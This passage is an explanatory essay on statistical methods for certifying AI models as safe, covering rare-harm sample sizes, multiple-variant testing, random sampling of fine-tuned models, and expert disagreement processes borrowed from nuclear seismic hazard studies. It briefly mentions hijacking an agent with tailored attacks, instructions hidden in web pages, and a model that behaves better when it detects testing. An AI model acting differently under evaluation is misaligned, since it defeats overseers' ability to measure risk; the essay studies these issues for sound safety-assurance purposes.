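Sending the same prompt several times raises a similar problem. Kaur's example is an old Anthropic model card, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't report how many were harmful. Readers can work out the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

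One response per prompt can also mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, varying the random seed and temperature. A single response matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and using three responses raised this to 95%. The majority verdict is a lenient standard for rare harm, though, because a prompt still counts as safe if 9 of its 20 responses are dangerous.

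What counts as one trial depends on the threat model. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. When the claim is about what attackers can achieve, one trial should therefore be a whole attack, including the retries. Kaur makes the same point about experts who adapt each prompt to the last response. An expert who sends a hundred prompts this way has run one trial, and to run a second she has to start again with nothing carried over.

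### Why clean results say little about rare harms

Kaur calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the harm rate is $p$, and $H_0$ the hypothesis that it is some fraction $r$ of that, such as half. After $n$ clean trials, the odds of $H_1$ against $H_0$ are multiplied by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

A value near 1 means the result hardly matters. Suppose a certifier thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, and then sees 520 clean trials, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful prompts. Her probability for the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If she is instead choosing between 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%, because a model with either rate would probably have produced a clean result.

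Kaur calls the most that any one result can shift the odds, within a given testing budget, the *evidential ceiling*. A clean result reaches the ceiling in the direction of safety. To multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less with at most $N_{\max}$ trials, the harm rate in question has to be above approximately

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 trials, $r = 0.5$ and a requirement that the odds at least halve, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below this rate, even a test with no observed failures can't halve the odds.

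The table gives the number of clean trials for several rates. The last two columns compare each rate with half that rate.

| Harm rate | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials to cut the odds tenfold | Trials to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

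The certifier's choice of $\tau$ depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and she starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, she should require evidence that cuts those odds by a factor of 100. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is ample for testing a failure rate of 1 in 100 but far too few for 1 in 1,000.

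The mathematics is simple, and Kaur does not claim it is new. The boundary depends heavily on the inputs. A developer with a cheap automatic scorer could run a million trials and lower the boundary to 1.4 in a million. Requiring a hundredfold cut with 100,000 trials raises it to about 9 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent, which becomes harder to believe as a test suite grows, because its writers run out of different things to ask.

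Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure, and finds that the clean result is stronger evidence when harm is common. At a rate of 1% and 520 trials, it provides 1.4 times as much evidence. Both results are evidence for the lower rate in that case, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 trials. A single failure would still be worth examining, since one reproducible failure proves that the model can do the harmful thing, and no number of clean results can disprove that.

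### Better tests instead of bigger ones

A test is informative if unsafe models fail it much more often than safe ones do. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial elicits harm from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After $n$ trials without harm, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Kaur gives some illustrative values. If a team of experts succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five unsuccessful campaigns cut the odds by less than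 a factor of eight. The team's success rate against unsafe models is the same in both cases, so a high attack success rate doesn't show that a test is good at distinguishing unsafe models from acceptable ones.

The comparison with 4,400 prompts somewhat overstates what the experts can do. No team is likely to distinguish a model with a 0.1% rate from one with a 0.05% rate that sharply. Experts could more plausibly do this for a coarser question, such as whether the model can complete the task at all.

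To use this approach, the certifier has to estimate both chances. For $q_1$ she needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, so that she can measure how often the team gets the model to show it. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. For $q_0$ she needs models that are known to be acceptable, which is harder. If the model under test can tell that it's being tested and behaves better because of it, its clean record is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

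*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful outputs and uses methods for estimating rare events to work out how often these would occur normally. In general, if steering makes an output 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This takes fewer samples than waiting for harm to occur without steering. Kaur's boundary would move, according to Kaur, if a method's testing effort rose more slowly than $1/p$ as harm got rarer. The steering method may be one such method, but it estimates the risk of a given prompt, so the tester still has to think of the prompt.

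### Testing every variant on the list

Suppose the company had named three of the original 60 variants as exceptions before testing, with good grounds for each. The certifier wants to claim at 95% confidence that the rate is under 1% in every one of the remaining 57 variants.

Fifty-seven tests, each with a 5% chance of error, need no correction if the claim is accepted only when all of them pass. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) showed this with the example of upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. A buyer can test each property at the 5% level and accept the fabric only if it passes all nine. The chance of accepting a fabric that falls short on any of them is then at most 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test and usually cite the version of the paper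 that Berger published in 1982.

The proof takes three steps:

1. If the overall claim is false, at least one variant has a rate of 1% or more.
2. To issue the certificate, the certifier needs a clean result in that variant.
3. She gets one at most 5% of the time, so she issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time.

The argument holds however the variants' results are related, so it still applies when several variants share the same weights. The worst case is one variant that only just misses the standard while all the others easily meet it. If two variants' results are unrelated and both have a rate of exactly 1%, the chance that both pass is only about 0.25%.

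So 299 attempts in each variant are enough, or $57 \times 299 = 17{,}043$ in all. No correction for multiple testing is needed because, as *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains, the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the overall hypothesis wrongly.

### Choosing the exceptions afterwards

Now suppose that the certifier tests all 60 variants, drops the ones that fail and certifies the rest. Each bad variant then has its own chance of passing by luck. If all 60 had a rate of exactly 1% and she made 299 attempts on each, she would certify about three of them.

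The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021) justifies it with the same upper limit that made a joint budget for exceptions work. With 60 tests, each may have an error of only $0.05/60$, or about 0.083%. Then

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/60)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 705.5,$$

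so the certifier needs 706 clean attempts per variant, or 42,360 in all.

This is more than she needs if she promised beforehand to drop at most three variants. With four bad variants, she issues a false certificate only if at least one of them passes by luck, and any of the four could. With five bad variants, at least two have to pass, which is less likely. The chance of a false certificate is therefore at most four times the chance that a bad variant passes, so dividing the 5% by four is enough. This takes 437 attempts per variant, or 26,220 in all.

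A certificate for "all remaining variants" is a single claim that one bad variant makes false, so the certifier has to control the chance of any error. A company might object that it makes a separate claim about each variant and so doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) defends this principle for researchers who draw separate conclusions from separate tests. The objection would be fair if a customer had already chosen one variant and only wanted to know about that one.

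A correction also accounts only for chance. If a variant failed, there must still be a reason to consider it negligible, however many attempts the company makes in the other variants.

### The cost of demanding perfection

A plan that allows no failures can easily reject a safe model. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 in every variant, a hundred times better than the company claims. The chance that all 17,043 attempts come out clean is

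$$0.9999^{17{,}043} \approx 0.18.$$

So the company would fail to get its certificate about 82% of the time. The table compares this plan with three others.

| Plan | Attempts per variant | Attempts in all | Chance that the safe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three exceptions fixed beforehand, no failures allowed | 299 | 17,043 | 18% |
| Three exceptions fixed beforehand, one failure allowed per variant | 473 | 26,961 | 94% |
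| Up to three variants dropped afterwards, error divided by four | 437 | 26,220 | 75% |
| Up to three variants dropped afterwards, error divided by 60 | 706 | 42,360 | 41% |

The second plan is the best choice for an honest company that can run the extra attempts. It needs about 58% more attempts than the first plan, but it raises the safe model's chance of passing from 18% to 94% and still keeps the risk of a false certificate to at most 5%.

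*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* mentions a remedy that requires less testing, which is to allow each test an error rate above 5%. That may suit a psychologist who would otherwise miss a real effect. For a safety certificate, it raises the chance of approving a model with one bad variant, and extra attempts would fix the problem without that added risk.

### Sampling from a long list

Some lists are too long to test in full. If the company has 2,000 customers with their own fine-tuned models, for example, the certifier could test a random sample of those models and estimate how many of the rest would fail.

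If 5% of the models fail, the chance that a random sample of $N$ contains no failures is $0.95^N$, which drops below 5% at $N = 59$. So if 59 randomly chosen models all pass, the certifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 2,000 would fail. She can say the same after testing 93 models with at most one failure, or 124 with at most two.

Nuclear engineers know these numbers from Wilks's formula. In 1941, the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how to set limits that cover a given share of a product, a problem from factory quality control. According to Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, the German company GRS began using his method for simulated reactor accidents at the end of the 1980s. Engineers run the simulation 59 times with randomly chosen inputs and take the highest temperature.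 They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of possible runs would stay below it. Mendizábal Sanz, who writes from a regulator's point of view, insists that the sample be truly random and that the starting assumption be that the plant does not meet the limit.

The method is conservative with small samples. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a distribution where the correct answer was 1.645, and 59 runs gave 2.313, about 41% too high. Similarly, if only 1% of the models on a certifier's list fail, a sample of 59 would still contain at least one failing model about 45% of the time, and the company would miss out on a certificate it deserved.

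The 95% figure for coverage is also a convention from reactor safety. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* traces it to guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which considered a 95% probability that the reactor core would stay coolable in a simulated accident high enough. That judgement about reactors does not justify accepting 99 dangerous models among 2,000.

A simulation gives a definite temperature, but the certifier needs hundreds of attempts to judge a single AI model, and the result can still be wrong. A model that fails 1% of attempts will get through 299 attempts without failing about 5% of the time. Allowing for this raises the sample from 59 models to 62, or 18,538 attempts. Sampling reduces the amount of testing by less when the list is short. With only 60 variants, she would have to test 38, chosen at random without repeats, to show that fewer than 5% fail.

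### Discarding the worst results

A developer may want to ignore a few bad results and claim the best limit that holds for the others. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, worked out how much this costs. In their problem, someone chooses $d$ numbers to get the best result while meeting requirements that vary at random. She draws $N$ cases, discards $k$ of them by any rule she likes, and finds the best choice that satisfies the rest. With confidence $1-\beta$, her choice will violate the requirement in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases, provided that

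$$\binom{k+d-1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

If the company chooses only the limit it will claim, then $d = 1$ and the first factor is 1. With $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ both at 5%, the company needs 59 cases if it discards none and 93 if it discards one, the same numbers that Wilks's formula gives. If its engineers also tune a safeguard on the same cases, then $d = 2$, and the company needs 93 cases if it discards none and 142 if it discards one.

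Campi and Garatti use a simple example to show why discarding is worthwhile. Suppose we want the smallest number that is larger than at least 80% of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which is 0.8. One way to estimate it is to draw 15 numbers and take the largest, which averages 0.94. Another is to draw 552, discard the 93 largest, and take the largest that remains, which averages 0.83. Both methods have about a 3.5% chance of giving an answer below 0.8, but the second usually gets much closer to 0.8.

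The developer can discard results after seeing them without the correction needed for choosing exceptions afterwards, because she is making a different claim. She claims that the limit fails in at most 5% of the whole list, and the discarded cases count towards that 5%. She doesn't claim that it holds in every case she kept and every untested one. This is a share rule, so it has the problems that share rules have when someone combines several claims.

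The theorem also requires the requirements to be convex, which means that a blend of two acceptable choices is acceptable too. A claimed limit meets this condition, but a model's safeguards may not. The first factor in the formula makes it more conservative than necessary when $d$ is above 1. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) proves a tighter bound for cases discarded in batches.

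### Whose distribution?

Wilks's formula and the discarding theorem both require the certifier to draw variants at random from a distribution, which sets each variant's chance of being picked. The 5% is a share of that distribution. For the 2,000 fine-tuned models, the obvious choice is to give each model the same chance, although someone could reasonably prefer to weight them by number of users.

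Most disputed lists have no obvious choice of weights. Suppose the company weights variants by current use, which gives the failing ones a total weight of 0.5%. Its critics weight them by what an attacker would try, which gives the same variants 20%. A random sample of 59 drawn with the company's weights would contain no failures about 74% of the time. With the critics' weights, that would happen about twice in a million samples. Both samples would be random, and neither would show which weights are right.

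If the parties can at least write down their distributions, the certifier can draw 59 variants from each and require every one to pass. If they all do, she can say with 95% confidence that the failing share is below 5% on both distributions. Berger's argument applies here too, so she doesn't need to correct for running two tests.

She can also set a limit on how far the distributions differ. If nobody gives any variant more than ten times the weight she does, a share of failing variants below 0.5% on her distribution guarantees a share below 5% on theirs. She would then need to test 598 variants without a failure instead of 59, so the amount of testing rises in proportion to the disagreement.

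Neither method works if one person gives a variant no weight and another thinks it is the main danger. Both methods also fail against an attacker who looks for weak variants.

### What tests can't show about untested variants

Kaur also argues that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on harm under another, because the prompts that cause harm could be almost absent from the test and common in real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur acknowledges that this doesn't show that the sets differ from real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users.

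Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, prove a sharper result about robots. Engineers often plan a robot's movements in a simulator and have only a few observations of the real machine. If a plan takes the robot into conditions where nobody has observed it, many different real machines fit the same data but move in very different ways. Huang and colleagues show that a method for certifying such plans can't have all three of these properties:

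- It is right about every machine that fits the data.
- Its prediction is narrow enough to be useful.
- It assumes nothing about how the machine behaves away from the data.

Their own method gives up the third. It requires a limit on how quickly the simulator's error can change from one condition to another, which the engineers have to justify separately. Very different errors in two nearby conditions would refute the limit, but observations can't establish it for conditions nobody has observed.

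This applies only loosely to language models, but it clarifies what a certifier is doing when she extends a result to an untested variant. She might assume that the rate in a new language is within half a percentage point of the rate in the languages she tested. A bad result in one more language would disprove that assumption, while good results would make it more plausible without proving it for the next language. The engineers can also measure how far apart two conditions are, but there is no agreed measure of the distance between threat models such as a lone novice and an instruction hidden in a web page, so it's hard to say which tested variant is nearest to the untested one.

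Random sampling avoids this problem only because it connects the tested variants to the untested ones. If the parties reject the distribution, they lose that connection and need a separate argument for each untested variant.

### When to search instead

When the certifier can't justify a distribution over variants, searching for failures is usually a better use of her money. A failure counts against the claim however she found it, so she doesn't need to know how likely the variant was. Searching also suits misuse claims, because attackers look for failures too. The CAISI team hijacked its agent far more often after writing attacks for that model, and drawing more of the stock attacks at random wouldn't have revealed the weakness.

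However, an unsuccessful search is hard to interpret. Wilks's formula doesn't apply to fifty-nine variants that a specialist picked because they looked dangerous, since they aren't a random sample. The certifier can test the search by planting some failures herself. For example, she could add ten models that she has fine-tuned to complete the dangerous task, without telling the searchers which ones they are. If the searchers find nine of the ten and nothing else, that is decent evidence against other weaknesses of that kind, but it would be weak evidence if they found only three. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so the share of planted models found probably overestimates the share of real weaknesses the search would find.

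I would test all 30 variants covered by the invented company's narrower claim, which excludes the fine-tuned version. At 473 attempts per variant, with one failure allowed, that comes to 14,190 attempts, including 2,838 in the six variants that have no results yet. Sampling would save little on a list this short. I would search the fine-tuned models for failures, since there may be thousands of them and an attacker needs only one that fails.

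## Justifying the set when experts disagree about it

The plan to test 30 variants works only if everyone accepts that set. Six of the variants involve an honest employee who gives the model too much access. Suppose a critic insists on including this threat, and the company objects that it isn't responsible for its customers' mistakes.

Adding a sixth threat model raises the number of variants from 60 to $4 \times 3 \times 6 = 72$, but most of them are not in dispute. The narrower claim doesn't cover the 18 variants with the fine-tuned version, and another 24 use set-ups that don't suit the product or the attacker. The company accepts 24 of the remaining 30 and disputes six.

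Suppose also that the certifier has tested all 30 variants. The model completes the dangerous task in under 1% of attempts in the 24 agreed variants and in five of the six disputed ones. The rate is 3% in the sixth, which combines the updated release, the strongest set-up and an employee who has given the model too much access. The certificate now depends on whether that variant belongs on the list. It would have been better to settle this before testing, because the company now knows that it wants the variant left out.

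### How earthquake experts decide what to include

In the 1980s, the Electric Power Research Institute and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each estimated the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their results differed considerably, partly because they collected and combined expert opinions in different ways. According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991*, Livermore recognised that a single expert's model of ground shaking could dominate the upper end of its results.

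The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two other sponsors asked the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) for guidance on estimating seismic hazard. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee concluded that differences between hazard estimates came from procedure rather than technical matters. Engineers call the procedure it recommended the SSHAC process.

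The process separates people who argue for a model from people who judge it. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, describe these main roles:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Resource expert | Supplies data and specialist knowledge |
| Proponent | Argues for a particular model |
| Evaluator | Compares all the models and works out how much uncertainty remains |
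| Integrator | Makes sure the evaluators hear every credible view, and produces the combined result |
| Peer reviewer | Follows the project and checks its methods and reasoning |

An expert who has spent years promoting a model can still become an evaluator, but must set aside their loyalty to it. Hanks and colleagues warn that some experts are much better suited to being proponents than evaluators.

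There are four study levels. At Level 1, usually one analyst reads the literature and estimates the uncertainty. At Level 2, the analyst's team also contacts proponents of rival models. At Level 3, the team and the proponents meet in workshops. At Level 4, several evaluators or teams each build their own model, and an integrator combines the models.

Studies at the two higher levels hold at least three workshops:

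1. The participants identify the questions that affect the hazard most and the data that bear on them.
2. Proponents defend their models, and the evaluators question them.
3. The evaluators present preliminary models, find out which of their choices change the result, and defend those choices.

The evaluators then revise their models, and the peer reviewers write a closing letter.

Evaluators record their conclusions in a logic tree, which has a branch for each model they consider defensible and a weight for how much they trust it. As an invented example, suppose three models put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1, 4 and 100 in 100,000, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The average is

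$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 100 = 11.8 \text{ in } 100{,}000.$$

The least trusted model accounts for about 85% of this. Even at a weight of 1%, it would add 1 in 100,000, as much as the most trusted model's whole estimate. Whether a branch is included can therefore matter more than its exact weight. NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* tells evaluators to leave out models they find indefensible rather than give them a low weight just to seem inclusive.

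The main drawbacks are the time and people required. A Level 4 earthquake study for Yucca Mountain took four years, with six teams of three experts assessing where earthquakes start and seven more experts assessing how the ground would shake. The NRC's 2012 guidance says the big jump in cost comes between Levels 2 and 3. Hanks and colleagues think the extra evaluators at Level 4 don't necessarily produce a better answer, but do give more confidence that the study has captured the range of views.

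### Why the goal changed

The 1997 goal was to represent the views of the "informed technical community", meaning the views that experts in the field would hold if they had all seen the project's data and taken part in its discussions. Almost none of them had, so the community was hypothetical. Some people ignored the word "informed" and thought the goal was to poll experts.

In 2012, the NRC replaced it with the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. Evaluators must still consider other experts' views, but the result should include only interpretations with a good technical defence.

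The 2012 goal gives a lone critic a better chance of getting a threat onto the list than a poll would. If few AI safety experts worry that employees will mistakenly give a model too much access, a poll would leave that threat out. Under the 2012 goal, the critic can get it added by showing that employees often grant too much access and that the model could then do harm. A threat that many experts worry about would come off the list if no good argument supported it.

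However, someone still has to judge which arguments are good. Hanks and colleagues point out that the only way to verify that a study captured the community's views is to repeat it with different experts, which nobody had done. The 2018 guidance has the same problem with defensible interpretations. It says there is no quantitative test of success, so confidence has to come from following the process and from the peer reviewers' endorsement.

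A logic tree also isn't designed to give a yes-or-no answer. If the evaluators gave mistaken access a weight of 30%, the tree would put 70% of its weight on the company's claim being true. Certifying the claim on that basis would be using a share rule with subjective weights. A certifier who follows the unanimity rule should use the process to decide which branches are defensible, then check the claim on each one.

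### Four teams and one Swiss reactor

In Switzerland, experts disagreed even after a long study of earthquake risk to nuclear plants. The regulator, the Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI), requires Level 4 earthquake studies for these plants. The plant operators finished one in 2004 and began refining it in 2008. According to their industry body, swissnuclear (2024), the operators wanted stable, long-lived results and a high degree of regulatory assurance.

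ENSI (2015) reports that four teams' estimates of the largest earthquake each area could produce ranged from magnitude 5.5 to 8.0. For the area around the Leibstadt plant, two teams put over 90% of their weight on a maximum below 6.1. A third team's distribution began at 6, and the fourth team's peaked at 7. These differences are large, because an increase of one unit in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy.

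ENSI had made 396 review comments during the project. It accepted the models of ground motion and local soil effects but rejected the model of earthquake sources, and therefore the hazard results. It thought the four teams would have overlapped more if they had received enough feedback. The experts did not see the combined earthquake rates implied by their choices until the final meeting, two years after they had finished their work.

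The project's leaders rejected this. Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015), in *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*, replied that the teams received extensive feedback over more than two years. They also said comparing maximum magnitudes isn't very meaningful, because the teams drew the boundaries of their earthquake areas differently.

Much of the dispute was about which goal applied. ENSI officially followed the 1997 guidelines and expected each team to represent the whole community's view, so a lack of overlap suggested something had gone wrong. Abrahamson and Coppersmith followed the 2012 guidance, which doesn't require the teams to agree. Both sides could say they had followed the SSHAC process, because nobody had settled which version of the guidelines applied.

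Abrahamson and Coppersmith are right that two defensible interpretations can be far apart, but ENSI's argument about upper limits is harder to answer. The teams' maximum magnitudes for Leibstadt ranged from 6.4 to 8.0. ENSI argued that if 8.0 is defensible, it should be the upper limit for every team, and if it isn't, the team that proposed it has a problem. Different boundaries may explain some of this difference. Still, a certifier should reason about variants as ENSI did about magnitudes, because an unrestricted claim is false if it fails in even one defensible variant.

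The case also shows the risk of deciding too early what matters. The operators had planned only limited work on earthquake sources because they expected changes there to have little effect. ENSI accepted that plan at first, but warned that the project would have to test the assumption. ENSI later found that much of the change in the hazard results came from the work on earthquake sources, which had received the least effort.

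A similar problem arises when the process leaves out something important. Analysts have often worked outside the SSHAC process when estimating how soil and rock near the surface change the shaking. *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2* (Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) applied the process at two sites and found that the uncertainties in this step were at least as large as those in the parts the process usually covers. A certifier could make the same mistake by holding three workshops on threat models but letting one engineer choose the prompts.

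The pool of experts is also small. Hanks and colleagues say that only five or six people stand out as leaders in ground-motion research in the United States, and that they appear in one major study after another. Coppersmith helped write the 1997 guidelines and the 2018 update. When Klügel criticised the first Swiss study, Abrahamson and Coppersmith joined eight others in writing the reply, *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005). The people defending the process were often those who had designed or run it, though this doesn't make them wrong. AI certification would have a similar difficulty, since many of the people with the best knowledge of the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them.

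AI certifiers can test a disputed variant to find out whether the model fails in it, so the experts only have to argue about whether the variant is realistic. This is an advantage over seismic hazard analysis, where Renault (2017), in *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results*, says that checking results against data is very difficult, if not impossible.

### Reporting a primary list and a wider list

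An easier approach is to report the answer with and without the disputed variants. Qin and Tong do this for disputed readings of a benchmark. In an older example, *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), part of a US Department of Energy standard, plots the average earthquake hazard at the Savannah River nuclear site with and without the disputed Livermore expert's input. Readers can see how much the average depends on that expert without first deciding whether the expert is right.

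A certifier would work as follows:

1. Put the variants that all parties accept on the primary list.
2. Add the disputed variants to make the wider list, and record who proposed each one, who objects and why.
3. Fix both lists before testing.
4. Test every variant and report the answer for each list.
5. If the answers differ, name the variants responsible.

Adding variants can't remove a failure, so a claim that fails on the primary list also fails on the wider one. The parties therefore need to keep arguing about which variants to include only if the claim holds on the primary list and fails on the wider one.

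The invented company's claim, for example, holds for the 24 agreed variants but fails for the 30 because of the updated release in the strongest set-up with mistaken access. Reporting this is much more useful than reporting that "experts disagree about 12 of 72 variants", because the parties then know which fact to investigate.

Reporting the wider result requires extra testing of disputed variants, some of which may turn out to be unrealistic. Readers may also treat the wider result as a footnote to the primary one. The company then has a reason to dispute every variant it expects to fail, because an objection alone moves a variant off the primary list. To prevent this, an outside reviewer should check the objections and put a variant on the primary list if the company has no good argument against it.

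This method also leaves open what to do when the two answers differ, so a customer deciding whether to use the model still has to choose a list.

### Lists that grow with the stakes

One proposal is to choose the list according to what could go wrong. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and Decision*, starts from the idea that people need more confidence in a belief before they act on it when more is at stake. In his model, a person has several sets of probability estimates, each contained in the next:

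$$C_1 \subseteq C_2 \subseteq C_3 \subseteq \dots$$

A small set of estimates gives precise answers, but a decision-maker has little confidence that it includes the right estimate. Enlarging the set increases her confidence but makes the answers less precise. She chooses a set based on the stakes, then takes the action with the best worst-case result over that set.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, apply this to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which often give a finding both a probability and a level of confidence. They argue that a decision with more at stake should rest on a probability range that scientists hold with more confidence, which will usually be wider.

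Suppose the company can offer its model in a small trial or release it to everyone. The estimated chance of a serious accident, based on the five agreed threats, is 0.1% to 0.2%. If the certifier also includes estimates that count mistaken access as a threat, the range is 0.1% to 4%. The expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do.

| | Small trial | General release |
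|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Damage from an accident | $2 million | $200 million |
| Worst expected harm, agreed threats only | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Worst expected harm, with mistaken access | $80,000 | $8 million |

In both cases, the benefit exceeds the worst expected harm if the set includes only the agreed threats, and the harm exceeds the benefit if the set also includes mistaken access. Someone who uses the same set for every decision would therefore approve both or refuse both. Under Hill's approach, the certifier can use the small set for the trial and the large set for the general release, so she approves the trial and refuses the release. She would require the claim to hold in 24 of the 30 variants for the trial and in all 30 for the release.

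This matches how careful people behave, and it lets the company start small and gather evidence about mistaken access. But the company could exploit it by asking for 100 small trials that would each pass on their own, even though together they would have the same benefit and possible damage as the general release. To prevent this, the certifier has to add up the stakes of related decisions before choosing a set.

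The parties may also disagree about the stakes. The critic thinks mistaken access could cause a major accident, and the company doesn't. That is why they disagree about the list, and it would also lead them to choose different sets. Someone also has to decide the order in which to add threats as the stakes rise. These choices are easy to write down, but the parties should agree on them before they know which set would lead to the product's approval.

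### How much the list can grow before the claim fails

The certifier could also turn the question round and look for the conditions in which the claim fails. Planners do this in robust decision making, a method for choosing policies when people can't agree on how likely different futures are. Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, describe a part of it called scenario discovery:

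1. Run a computer model of the policy under many combinations of assumptions.
2. Mark every combination in which the policy fails.
3. Use an algorithm to find a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes.
4. Ask the people making the decision how seriously they take that description.

The analyst judges a description by its coverage, the share of all failures that it includes, and its density, the share of the cases it includes that are failures. "The fine-tuned version in the strongest set-up" describes five of the company's original 60 variants, including all three that fail, so its coverage is 100% and its density is 60%. Limiting it to the expert, the organised group and the customer's employee raises the density to 100% but makes the description longer.

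This gives people something concrete to discuss. But both numbers depend on which combinations the analyst ran, so scenario discovery can't find a failure in a combination the analyst left out.

For the disputed list, a certifier might want to report the smallest enlargement that makes the claim false. Counting the added variants doesn't help, because under the unanimity rule, one failing variant is always enough. It's more useful to measure how far conditions have to change. Let $U(0)$ be the conditions everyone accepts, and let $U(h)$ include everything within a distance $h$ of them. The margin is

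$$\hat{h} = \max\{\, h : \text{the claim is true throughout } U(h) \,\}.$$

This is close to the measure of robustness in info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed.

Suppose the failing test gave the updated release six permissions it didn't need. The certifier tests it with one extra permission, then two, up to six. The rate stays under 1% with up to three extra permissions and exceeds 1% with four or more. The company reports a margin of three, counted from no mistakes. Each of the six steps takes 473 attempts, so testing one version in one set-up takes 2,838 attempts.

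The critic then surveys the company's customers and finds that a typical one has already granted three unnecessary permissions. For that customer, the margin is zero, and one more mistake makes the claim false. Nobody disputes the test results, but the company's starting point makes the product look much safer than the critic's does.

Sniedovich makes a more general version of this criticism in *A Bird's View of Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2010). The method looks at conditions near a best estimate, but people use it because they are very unsure of that estimate. If the estimate is far from the truth, a large margin around it may mean little. A certifier who reports a margin should therefore also report the estimate and the evidence for it. The survey of customers is much better evidence than the company's assumption that nobody makes mistakes.

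Permissions are easy to count, but most threat models have no such scale. For those, the certifier should name the variant that fails and give no margin.

### Who gets to decide

All four methods leave someone with the power to include or exclude a variant. Everyone who might hold that power has useful knowledge but also a reason to misuse it.

| Party | What it knows best | What it has at stake |
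|---|---|---|
| Developer | The system and its test results | Sales, and liability after an accident |
| Outside reviewer | How similar claims have failed | Reputation, and perhaps future work from the developer |
| Regulator | The law and its own standards for acceptable risk | Blame for an accident or for blocking a useful product |
| People exposed | How people really use the product | Their own safety, and the benefits they would lose without it |

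The developer should propose the first list of variants, because nobody else knows the product as well. But it shouldn't have the final say, because then it could remove every variant where the safety claim fails.

Outside reviewers are better placed to judge the boundary, as long as their role is clear. The 2012 guidance limits peer reviewers to judging whether evaluators have justified their models and weights. Abrahamson and Coppersmith complained that ENSI's reviewers went further and offered their own technical interpretations. But ENSI was also the regulator and had the authority to reject the study, so it had good reason to ask whether the answer was right as well as whether the experts had justified it. Giving the two jobs to different people would make it clearer which kind of objection the developer has to answer.

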